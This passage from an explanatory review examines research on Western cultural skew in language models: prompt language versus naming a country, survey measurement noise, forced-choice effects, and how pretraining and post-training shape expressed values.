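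The studies disagree on whether using the local language adds anything once the prompt names the country. Liu and colleagues found that it did for both China and Germany. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, it helped for China (0.53 against 0.43) but hurt for Germany (0.80 against 0.85), and made little difference on average. The choice of languages may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues included only countries where the survey used a single language, and only languages that the models support, which left out Arabic, Hindi, Persian and Turkish. One team also collected answers as percentages and the other as a single number. Three years earlier, Durmus and colleagues had found no consistent benefit from asking their model in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, so better models may also explain some of the difference.

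Naming the country is worthwhile, and users can do so in whichever language is convenient, but the answers are still a poor substitute for a survey of people who live there.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The questions so far concern religion, sex, politics and work, which people argue about in public and in print. Eriksson and colleagues tested whether models' answers reflect how societies differ over ordinary behaviour. They used a 2023–2024 survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey combined 15 behaviours, such as talking, flirting and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios. Respondents rated how appropriate each was on a six-point scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

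The researchers named a society and asked each of four models, five times per scenario, to estimate the average rating people there would give. This is closer to a test of knowledge than of values, because every estimate has a right answer.

| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the surveyed spread | Average correlation with the surveyed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
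| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

The first column measures how much a model's estimates differed between societies, relative to the survey. For each scenario, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. All four models' estimates varied less than half as much as the survey averages. The second column gives the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages, which measures how well a model distinguished stricter societies from more relaxed ones, regardless of the size of the gap. Even Gemini's correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between societies. In roughly half to two-thirds of the scenarios, depending on the model, the correlation was below 0.30.

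Within a single society, the models' ratings of behaviour varied more across the 150 scenarios than people's did. A general avoidance of extreme ratings therefore does not explain why the models underestimated differences between societies.

Language models seem to capture which countries disapprove of sex in public or before marriage, but rather little of what else people there find rude. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, the models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. In general, the more often respondents had named vulgarity as the likely objection to a behaviour, the more accurately the models identified where people objected to it. The researchers suggest that people may write more openly about such differences, so that more of them end up in training data. Similarly, the models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* followed national differences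 best on questions about religion, casual sex and sex before marriage.

The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of the respondents in a society were students. Models that described whole populations correctly might therefore look wrong against a sample of 28-year-olds. To check this, the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students in 54 societies and compared its estimates with the students' own ratings. The correlation was 0.30, against 0.28 for the general prompt, so the mismatch in populations explains very little. Changing the wording of the question or using a scale from 0 to 100 didn't remove the problem either. The researchers cannot say whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts fail to bring it out.

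They also repeated part of the test in local languages, with 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models recovered between 22% and 69% of the missing variation, but some of the added variation was spurious. When the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages, the extra differences followed the surveyed differences more closely in two models but not in the other two.

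When the researchers named no society, as the previous section described, the models' ratings were close to their own estimates for the United States but not especially close to what Americans said. Of the estimates for 90 societies, the American ones were the closest to these ratings for three models and the second closest for the fourth. This doesn't seem to be because the American estimates were typical, since they ranked between 40th and 81st in closeness to the average of the other societies. Without a named society, these models seem to default to a partly inaccurate picture of America.

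### Why language is a poor stand-in for culture

Naming a country works better than switching language, but people rarely do it. Someone in Cairo who wants advice about a wedding has little reason to say they are Egyptian, so the language of the prompt is often the model's only clue to their culture.

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models that score higher on standard tests of a language also come closer to the values of the people who speak it. They wrote prompts in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese that named no country and asked nine models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic. Another model sorted the imagined replies into those for and against, and the researchers compared the proportions with real survey data.

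There was no consistent link between a model's skill in a language and how closely its answers matched the values of that language's speakers. Among Google's Gemma models, the more skilled ones matched speakers' values more closely in all four languages (Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese). Among the OLMo models, from the American research institute AI2, this was true only in Danish and Dutch. Among OpenAI's models, skill made no clear difference in Danish or Dutch, and the more skilled models were further from speakers' values in English and Portuguese. A developer who improves a model's Portuguese therefore can't assume that its answers will better reflect Brazilians' values.

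The same study compared the models' answers with American opinion and with opinion in the countries where each language is native. All nine models were closer to American opinion when asked in English and in Portuguese, compared with one when asked in Danish and none in Dutch. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that the models match local opinion better in Danish and Dutch because each language is spoken mainly in one country, so text in it reflects a single culture.

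A simpler explanation for the Dutch result is that models can resemble Dutch opinion in nearly any language. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the models' answers matched Dutch opinion at 0.84 in Dutch, 0.78 in Chinese and 0.77 in Russian. Turkish is a better test because it is also spoken mainly in one country, but Turkish opinion is far from the models' defaults. When asked in Turkish, the models in that study matched American opinion at 0.69 and Turkish opinion at 0.28. The methods differ, so this doesn't refute the original explanation, but it suggests that having a language to itself is not enough to protect a country from the skew.

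Many countries share a language with others. The everyday-norms survey used the same Arabic questionnaire in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, yet people in the two countries rated the scenarios differently, so translation cannot explain the difference. Eriksson and colleagues named each country in the prompt and asked in both English and Arabic, but none of the four models reproduced the difference in either language. Without the country names, the models would have had even less information, because a question in standard Arabic looks the same whether it comes from Algiers or Riyadh.

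English is the extreme case. The advice audit described earlier counted one set of replies to English prompts as Nigerian, although nothing in the prompts pointed to Nigeria.

The reverse problem arises in countries with several languages. *LLMs and Cultural Values* pairs India with Hindi, so it compares answers in one language with the opinions of a population that speaks many. Liu and colleagues avoided this by leaving out countries such as Singapore, where the survey used Chinese, English and Malay. This makes the experiment cleaner, but it also limits their favourable results to places where language is the best guide to culture.

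It is unclear whether a model should express different values in different languages. Arguably, the same question should get the same answer everywhere, so that a Turkish speaker in Berlin does not receive different moral advice by switching from German to Turkish. But people who write in Turkish arguably also deserve answers that take account of how most Turkish speakers live. *LLMs and Cultural Values* points out that current models meet neither goal, because their answers vary too much to be consistent and too little in the right direction to be representative. Consistency seems easier to defend while the prompt language is such a weak clue to the user's culture. For example, a model that treats every Arabic speaker as an average Arab would be wrong about Algerians, Saudis or both.

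## How far can survey answers be trusted as a measure of a model's values?

Survey answers are reliable enough to show that most language models lean the same way, but not to match a particular model with a particular country. Making the prompt friendlier or blunter can shift some models' answers by as much as the difference between two quite different countries. Even a model whose average answers match a country's may not combine opinions the way people there do. There is also little evidence on how well a model's answers to general questions predict the advice it gives in a real situation.

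### Noise on the cultural map

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (August 2026), Nguyen and Ahmad tested how stable models' positions on the cultural map are. They put each of the map's ten questions in 30 wordings to twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open models. The wordings combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", with three tones. In the neutral tone they only introduced the question, in the friendly tone they invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and in the combative tone they demanded a direct answer. They also repeated one neutral wording ten times with different random seeds to measure how much the answer changed by chance.

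This gave them three standard deviations for each model and question. One measures how much the model's answer varies over the seeds, another how much it varies over the wordings, and the last how much the twelve models' average answers differ from one another. They combined these into a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (variation over seeds + variation over wordings) / variation between models

If the ratio is above 1, asking a question once cannot reliably distinguish the model from the average of the group. For example, the survey asks how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4o's answers varied by 1.03 over seeds and 0.98 over wordings, while the models differed by 1.46. The ratio is (1.03 + 0.98) / 1.46 = 1.38, so the noise is larger than the signal. Here is the same calculation for some other cases:

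| Model and question | Over seeds | Over wordings | Between models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, abortion | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.46 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o, homosexuality | 0 | 0 | 2.16 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, homosexuality | 0 | 1.23 | 2.16 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B, importance of God | 2.26 | 3.74 | 1.90 | 3.16 |

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 model-question pairs for which the researchers could calculate it. It exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o but never for the much smaller Qwen2.5 3B, so larger models are not necessarily steadier.

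The threshold is strict because adding the two kinds of noise gives an upper bound on their combined size. The usual formula for independent sources of noise (the square root of the sum of their squares) would reduce GPT-4o's ratio on abortion to 0.97. Based on the published figures, it would move roughly a dozen of the 49 pairs below 1.

A low ratio doesn't guarantee steady answers either. Claude's ratio of 0.57 on homosexuality looks acceptable, but only because the models differ so much on that question. In 25 of the other 29 wordings, Claude gave a different answer from the one it gave to the first. (The researchers ran Claude at settings that always return the same answer to the same prompt, so its zero for seeds is a minimum.)

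Researchers can reduce random noise by averaging over many wordings, as Tao and colleagues did with ten, but averaging doesn't remove the effect of tone if every wording has the same tone. Changing the tone moved Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.11 units on the map, but it moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4, about the average distance Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and the world's countries.

The general skew persisted despite all this. Nguyen and Ahmad could place ten of the twelve models on the map, and in the neutral tone all ten fell in the self-expressive half. On average, the friendly and combative tones moved the models further in that direction. The ten models' average position was only 0.39 units from the average Tao and colleagues found for GPT models.

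These results are consistent because the noise-to-signal ratio compares models with one another, not with countries. If all the models give similar answers, the variation between them is small and the ratio rises, even if their answers are far from most countries' answers.

The models agreed much less on the traditional-secular axis. Six were on the secular side of the midpoint and four on the traditional side, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, from the same company, were about three units apart. So the finding that models lean towards self-expression values is robust, but the finding that GPT-4o is closest to Finland is not. A position on the map means little without a margin of error. Nguyen and Ahmad asked all their questions in English, so they could not check whether the Chinese and Arabic models' positions would be steadier or different in their main languages.

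### Refusals and reworded questions

The two models missing from the map had refused to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion in any of the 30 wordings, and AceGPT, the model for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the question about pride in one's nationality.

Developers train assistants to be careful about contentious topics, which are often the ones on which countries differ most. If researchers leave out the models that refuse, their sample will lean towards models that give opinions. Counting a refusal as an answer in the middle of the scale is worse, because a model that always refuses would then look perfectly consistent.

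Rewording a survey question to avoid refusals can make the answers noisier, and the new question may no longer measure what the survey measured in people. AceGPT sometimes refused to say how important God was, so Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" instead. This was the noisiest of the ten questions, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they went back to the survey's own wording, the median fell to 0.95.

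### Does the format matter more than the country?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five larger models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on 180 questions from Durmus and colleagues' GlobalOpinionQA dataset. They changed only how the options appeared, such as by reversing a list that ran from "very important" to "not at all important", or by asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data.

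Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models which versions they preferred. Like the models' answers to questions about values, these preferences depended on the format of the question.

The same researchers asked whether a model that resembles a country on some values will resemble it on others. When they grouped models and countries using only some of Hofstede's six scores, the groupings were close to random and depended heavily on which scores they included. This may help explain why the same model can be closest to different countries on different questionnaires. A study that covers only a few topics is weak evidence about a model's values in general.

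They also found that models told to answer from a particular culture's perspective gave erratic answers, unlike any human pattern, even with prompts optimised for the purpose. Other evidence shows that naming a country usually brings answers closer to opinion there. Both can be true, because naming a country can improve the average match and still produce a combination of answers that hardly anyone in that country would give.

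Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, found something similar in JEV, a model that gives a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. They had it answer Hofstede's 24 questions as matched Saudi and American personas, using eight request formats. JEV's answers were almost perfectly repeatable, and switching from the American to the Saudi persona moved them in roughly the right direction in all eight formats.

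However, the difference between JEV's Saudi and American answers was off by about 60% of the published difference between the two countries. The main error was on long-term orientation, where the Saudi personas scored 33 points below the American ones, although the published Saudi score is 10 points higher. Repeating a question can therefore show that a model's answers are consistent, but not that they are accurate for Saudis.

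### Forced answers

Most of these tests make the model choose an option, which can create preferences that it would not otherwise express. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. When Khan and colleagues let a model say that it was indifferent, the main findings did not replicate. A model that only slightly favours one option can look strongly biased when it has to choose, because it may pick that option every time.

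Forcing a model to pick an answer can also make its values look further from a population's than they are. Using the World Values Survey and Hofstede's cultural dimensions, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou found in *Break the Checkbox* that models matched human cultural data better when they could answer more freely. Some of the distance between models and populations in multiple-choice studies may therefore come from the format, though this would not by itself explain why the models lean towards the West.

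### Matching the averages without resembling the people

People's opinions on different questions are often linked. Someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely than others to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model could match the national average on both questions without reproducing this link, and comparing averages would not reveal the problem.

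Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, developed a measure of whether a model's answers to different questions are related in the same way as people's. He gave four small models 143 questions based on the World Values Survey, in English, German and Czech. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in a single conversation, and he treated each conversation as one respondent. He then calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, once across the conversations and once across the people surveyed in a country. He calls the difference between the two tables of correlations the self-correlation distance. A distance of 0 would mean that the two tables match exactly.

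The table compares some of the English-language results with American data. The gap in averages is the mean squared difference, with every answer converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Gap in average answers | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, reasoning before answering | 0.022 | 1.62 |
| Mistral 7B, number only | 0.041 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning before answering | 0.059 | 1.29 |
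| Qwen 2.5 7B, number only | 0.074 | 2.13 |
| Between pairs of countries | 0.009 to 0.069 | 0.64 to 0.95 |

Mistral with reasoning is about as close to Americans in its average answers as some Western countries are to one another. But the structure of its answers is further from that of Americans than any two of the compared populations are from each other. The correlations between its answers are also much stronger than people's, which makes its opinions too easy to predict from one another. Many people hold views that don't usually go together.

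Some of the gap may be due to sample size. Libovický recommends dozens of conversations per model, while the survey interviewed at least 1,200 people in each country he used, and correlations from small samples are noisier. The models are also small and a few years old. But whatever the exact distances, researchers can't conclude from matching averages that a model could stand in for a country's population.

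The averages depended on how he ran the models. The results in the table come from sampling, in which a model picks its words partly at random, as chatbots normally do. When Mistral always picked the most likely next word, its gap from American averages rose from 0.022 to 0.188, more than twice the gap between Germans and Iranians (0.069). Many earlier studies used this setting because it takes little computing and gives repeatable results, but it may have made their models look less like people than they do in ordinary use.

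### When "yes" does not mean agreement

Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), by Braun, looked for the same tendency in language models, using over 37,975 variations of questions in English, German and Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that the models in Braun's study leaned towards "no" in English, the opposite of the human bias. Correcting the models' English answers for human-style agreement would therefore make them less accurate.

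For *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight recent models, in six languages, both whether acts in short moral stories were wrong and whether they were right, collecting 1.1 million replies. Every model was biased toward "no" in every language. On average, the share of replies condemning an act was about 22 percentage points lower when the question was "was it wrong?" than when it was "was it right?" Asking both ways and averaging the results removes this bias, but researchers who use only one wording will mistake it for a moral view.

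Negative questions cause a different problem. If someone asks "Do you not agree?", a Japanese speaker who disagrees would normally answer "yes", meaning "that's right, I don't". English speakers use either word. Huang and colleagues interpreted each opening "yes" or "no" by a fixed rule and compared it with the rest of the sentence. The two conflicted in 31% of replies to negative questions and 3% of replies to ordinary questions. When they used the whole sentence, the models' judgements of the stories hardly depended on the form of the question (a correlation of 0.94).

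The judgements also stayed fairly stable across languages. The researchers removed the pattern that all models shared within each language and compared what was distinctive about each model's judgements. For 39 of the 48 combinations of model and language, the closest match was the same model in another language; about 5 would be expected by chance. With free-sentence answers, only 15 combinations matched this way, perhaps because those answers were less finely graded.

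I think this is the best evidence here against the view that models' apparent values are only noise. Each model seems to have a recognisable moral profile, at least when researchers balance the wordings and the order of the options. But that profile doesn't have to resemble any country's. Judging whether a character in a story acted wrongly is also a narrower task than answering the World Values Survey.

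### Do people's general values predict their choices?

Even a perfect survey of a model would be of limited use if general values did little to predict particular decisions. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this on people in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* They recruited over 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for a dataset called Re³Culture. The participants filled in Hofstede's questionnaire and another, based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, that measures ten basic values such as security, conformity and self-direction.

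The participants then chose realistic questions that they considered important and distinctive in their culture. One question was whether to accept useful exam notes from a classmate who expects a favour in return. For each question, they ranked the values that mattered and wrote an answer, once from their own point of view and once from what they thought was their community's.

Participants' questionnaire answers barely predicted how they ranked values in concrete cases, such as whether they put security above self-direction. The questionnaire predicted the order of two values correctly about 53% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. This suggests that general values did little to guide these decisions. Priorities also changed with the topic. Participants put more weight on conformity than on self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice, but about three times as much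 weight on self-direction in questions about personal life choices.

The 53% probably understates the connection. A language model sorted the participants' chosen values into Schwartz's ten categories, and any mistakes it made would push the result towards 50%. The test also concerned individuals, while most research on models compares country averages. Individual quirks partly cancel out in an average, so a survey might predict how two countries' typical answers differ even if it predicts little about any one person. The change from topic to topic is harder to dismiss because it appears in averages over many people.

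Similar answers can also rest on different values. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared most about accurate, verified information, while the Chinese participant put public safety and social order first. A multiple-choice survey would record the same opinion for both, but they might well disagree about a true story that threatened to cause unrest.

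### How local models did on the same test

Yao and colleagues compared the participants' answers with those of three groups of models:

- general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro
- five regional models, including Japan's LLM-jp, South Korea's EXAONE and Singapore's SEA-LION
- 22 versions of Qwen3.5 27B, each trained further on survey answers or other cultural data for one of the four countries

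All three groups of models gave answers closer to the participants' on Schwartz's questionnaire when asked to answer as a member of the culture, or as a person with a given age, sex and background, but a substantial gap remained. Random subsets of the participants matched the full sample better than the models did, so neither developing a model in the region nor giving it extra cultural training made it an adequate substitute for asking people.

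The simulated people also differed from one another less than the real ones did, and they resembled adults under 45 more than older adults. In nearly all the cultures, their values were closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what participants themselves valued. A model can apparently learn a culture's public image better than its members' own opinions. The variety it misses is considerable. On Schwartz's questionnaire, demographic groups within a country differed by an average of 0.31, almost as much as the average of 0.35 between countries.

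Improving a model's survey score did not reliably improve its answers to concrete questions. Cultural role-play brought the general-purpose models' answers to Hofstede's questionnaire closer to people's answers, but it did not consistently help the models rank the values that mattered in realistic situations. A developer who relies on surveys to test a national model could therefore report progress that users would not notice.

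### From survey answers to advice

A defender of surveys can reply that a forced choice can reveal a general tendency without predicting every decision. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this some support. It turns World Values Survey questions into two-option dilemmas, for example replacing a question about the importance of religion with a decision about workplace policy. When the researchers checked these dilemmas against human responses, direct survey answers significantly predicted the choices on most of the values tested.

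This is compatible with the weak result from Re³Culture. Each dilemma was written to reflect one survey question, so a link between them is easier to find than one between a general questionnaire and a situation where several values compete. A statistically significant link can also be small.

For models, the evidence that survey tendencies carry over into advice is suggestive but indirect. The audit by Jeripity Venkata found that models gave individualist advice, which fits their lean towards self-expression on surveys. It also cites an analysis by Anthropic of about 308,000 real conversations, in which Claude often emphasised personal autonomy. Neither study also gave its models a values survey to test whether those with more individualist answers gave more individualist advice.

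To settle this, researchers would need to give a range of models both a survey and a set of dilemmas, in several wordings, and ask people in each country what they would advise. Until someone does, a survey score is reasonable evidence of which way a model's advice may lean, but not of how far that advice is from what local people would say.

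## Where in training does the skew come from?

A model could pick up its Western lean from the text used in pretraining, from the example answers and feedback used in post-training, or from both. The source matters to any country that wants its own model, because changing the pretraining means gathering billions of words of local text, while changing the post-training means paying local people to write and judge answers. Pretraining seems to supply a model's knowledge and associations, while post-training strongly affects which opinions it states. But many of the experiments don't measure answers to value questions, and some of their results conflict.

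### English text, translated text and local text

Developers of the leading multilingual models don't publish their pretraining text, so outsiders have to estimate its makeup from public collections. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) uses mC4, a collection of web pages sorted by language, which has 3.1 billion lines of English and 0.96 billion of Arabic.

The amount of text about a culture affects what a model can say about it. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, asked OLMo-7B, a small model with public pretraining data, to write about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model named more items it had memorised as belonging to a culture when that culture appeared often in the data, and it named no such items for some rarer cultures. It also tended to mention very common items whichever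 culture the prompt was about.

Adding text in a local language doesn't necessarily add much local content. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) took Arabic sentences from Twitter and removed a word from each, leaving a blank that only an Arab item could sensibly fill, such as the name of a dish in a post about Arab cooking. They paired Arab items with Western ones and counted how often a model gave the Western item the higher probability. The models they tested did so in roughly 40% to 65% of pairs, whereas an ideal model would be close to 0%.

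Models pretrained only on Arabic also scored badly, although most of the multilingual models were worse. A model choosing at random would score 50%, and the scores were about as high when the sentence contained no cultural clue. The models therefore mostly failed to use the Arab context, which is a weaker finding than a strong preference for Western things. Most models improved when given a few Arab examples first, but labelling the sentence as Arab had little effect.

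To find out why Arabic-only models did this, Naous and colleagues compared six collections of Arabic text, building a simple word-counting model from each and giving it the same test. Arabic Wikipedia, which developers often treat as high-quality text, was the most Western because many of its articles are about Western subjects. International news came second and general web pages third. Local newspapers and tweets were the least Western. The researchers suggest that machine translation may explain the result for web pages, since other researchers had found that a large share of all web text is machine-translated. They did not measure how much of their own Arabic text was machine-translated.

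Some of the problem comes from the language itself. In their follow-up, Naous and Xu gave models the same passages in Arabic and English and asked them to pick out a dish, name or place. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B identified 81% of Arab places and 96% of Western ones. In English, it identified 99% of Arab places and almost 100% of Western ones. One reason is that many Arab names are also ordinary Arabic words. The dish makloube, for example, is spelled like the adjective "flipped". Accuracy even fell for Arab items that appeared more than a million times in the Arabic text, so more text alone would probably not solve this.

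These tests are about food, names and places, so they are better evidence of how local text affects cultural knowledge than of how it affects values.

### English in the middle layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer transforms lists of numbers that represent the text, and the last one turns them into a prediction of the next word. Researchers can apply that final step to the numbers from an intermediate layer to see which word they would produce.

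Models trained mostly on English often produce an English word in their middle layers even when the final answer is in another language. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to supply the Japanese word for "hot". The middle layers produce the English word, and the later layers convert it to Japanese. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, English meanings were already readable at layer 22. Overwriting 400 of the 5,120 numbers in a layer could also make this model write in another language while mostly preserving the meaning.

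The internal space that languages share in a model does not have to be English, so a shared space does not by itself show that a question asked in Arabic passes through English and picks up English speakers' opinions on the way. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on five languages, with English making up from 90% to 20% of the text. They also trained one on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. In every 12-layer model, the early and late layers were more specific to a language and the middle layers were shared. The middle layers of Llama 2 may be easiest to decode into English simply because Llama 2 learned mostly from English.

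Other evidence suggests that the language of a question still matters inside the model. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Language over Content*, traced the internal features that Google's Gemma 2 2B used to answer questions about everyday culture. On a scale from 0 to 1, the features used for questions about the United States and China, both asked in American English, overlapped by 0.19. The features used for questions about the United States asked in American English and in Chinese overlapped by only 0.02. These scores cover the whole route from question to answer, including the layers that Harrasse and colleagues found to be language-specific, so the two results may be compatible.

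None of these experiments tested values. A model can use the same internal representation for "divorce" in every language without attaching the same opinion to it, just as a bilingual person can. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that changing the prompt language changes answers considerably, which we would not expect if every answer took on English speakers' opinions in the middle layers. A better test would be to train otherwise identical models on different shares of English and compare their answers to value questions in, say, Turkish.

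### Base models and chat models on international disputes

Bladon and Bent (2026) make the strongest claim that post-training causes the skew, in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They tested seven pairs of models, each made up of a base model and the chat model its developer built from it. Three pairs came from Western companies (Mistral AI, Meta and Google) and four from Chinese ones.

Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate. The researchers filled in the names of 28 pairs of countries, in both orders, and asked models which country had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably, and kept the 31 scenarios in which models usually switched their answer, as they should.

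They measured preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other:

preference for China = ln [P(China) / P(other country)]

A score of 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. Here are the results in English for the four Chinese families:

| Model | Developer | Base model | Chat model | Shift |
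|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu AI | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's base model was close to neutral, but its chat model favoured China by about 18 to 1. All three Western families moved the other way, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven families shifted towards their developer's side, and Yi was the exception.

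Six of the seven families shifted the same way, which is fairly weak evidence by itself because a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight if each family were equally likely to shift either way. But a test that also uses the sizes of the shifts gives a probability of about 3%. Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China. Baichuan's final score was statistically indistinguishable from neutral, and GLM's was slightly negative.

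Qwen's preference for China was about as strong in scenarios on sensitive subjects, such as sovereignty and nuclear programmes, as in those on trade or maritime boundary disputes like those over fishing. It was much stronger against Japan (+4.39) and the United States (+4.34) than against Indonesia (+0.78). When Bladon and Bent used invented countries, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong and disfavoured the English-sounding Bretherland. On the question of who was more justified, an instruction to be neutral reduced its preference for China from +3.09 to +1.37.

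The prompt language also mattered for some models. The chat model from the French company Mistral disfavoured France in English (−1.46) and favoured it in French (+0.45). Five of the seven chat models became more favourable to China when asked in Chinese, but Qwen became less so. Across all seven families, Chinese prompts did not have a clearly larger effect on chat models than on base models.

Forcing the models to choose a letter may have exaggerated some of these preferences. When Bladon and Bent let the models write a sentence or two of reasoning first, Qwen's preference for China fell from +2.91 to +0.84 and its final choices split almost evenly, but other models' preferences became stronger. Mistral's base model put only 0.04% of its probability on the two permitted letters, so its score means little. GLM's base model had unusually strong preferences, possibly because its developer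 had already trained it on example answers.

A more general problem is that base models are bad at answering questions. As Bladon and Bent acknowledge, a base model may have learned preferences from its text that a multiple-choice test doesn't detect. Post-training could therefore reveal an existing preference rather than create a new one. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

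A model that takes a country's side in a dispute doesn't necessarily share its people's values, either. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* compared three models with survey answers from three countries, and none was closest to the country it came from. Google's Gemma 3 12B matched Chinese respondents slightly better than American ones, which the researchers attribute more to the shape of the answer distributions than to any grasp of Chinese culture. Luther and Brown had also found both of their DeepSeek models closer to American values than to Chinese ones. So a model could defend China in a border dispute and still tell a Chinese user to put their career before their parents' wishes.

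### Example answers matter more than ratings

Bladon and Bent could not tell which part of post-training caused the shifts. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They often follow it with preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) carried out both steps themselves on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions, based on prompts from people in 75 countries, about 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. They then used GPT-4o to classify each reply as supporting the topic, opposing it or staying neutral.

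The example answers used to teach the models to follow instructions also quickly changed the opinions the models expressed. WildChat is a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Alpaca is a set of computer-generated examples, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive. Training the same Llama model on Alpaca raised its share of supportive answers about immigration by 15 points and barely raised its share of neutral ones.

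Preference optimisation with two popular datasets usually changed the models' values much less. With one of the datasets, most changes across three topics and three training methods were 13 points or smaller, though one method raised support for climate action by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse answers in both datasets mostly differed in style or length and expressed similar values, so the models had little to learn about values from them.

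They next generated pairs of answers, one supporting a position and one opposing it. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a common method, raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were marked as better. Marking the opposing answers as better moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because the earlier example answers had made opposition unlikely. Another method, which penalises departures from the earlier model, changed almost nothing.

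A developer who collects ratings from local people may therefore change a model's style but not its values, unless the rated answers differ in values. But Bhatia and colleagues did not study how the base models acquired their initial opinions, and they covered political issues rather than national cultures.

### Majorities grow, and preferences spread

Example answers written by many people will contain disagreements. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns from those disagreements. (Three of these researchers also ran the tests of translated prompts described earlier.) The study used Pew survey questions on which two groups of Americans, defined by party, education or religion, gave different majority answers. For each pair of groups, the researchers made 11 training sets, with the first group's share of the answers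 rising from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps.

They trained three base models on these sets using five combinations of methods, and measured how often the models sided with each group:

agreement with group 1 = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

A model would be amplifying the majority view if 70% of its training answers came from Democrats and it sided with Democrats 80% of the time. On reworded versions of the training questions, all five combinations of methods amplified the majority view. On new questions, the models also moved towards the majority, but by less, and the effect levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers. Amplification mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, although they still leaned towards the majority.

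A second round of training on example answers, balanced between the groups, could remove an existing lean. Direct preference optimisation was less effective. With it, a balanced set left a strongly Democratic or Republican model close to where it had started, and only a clear majority of answers from the other side brought the model back to the middle. Some longer combinations of methods could not restore balance with any of the 11 mixtures of answers.

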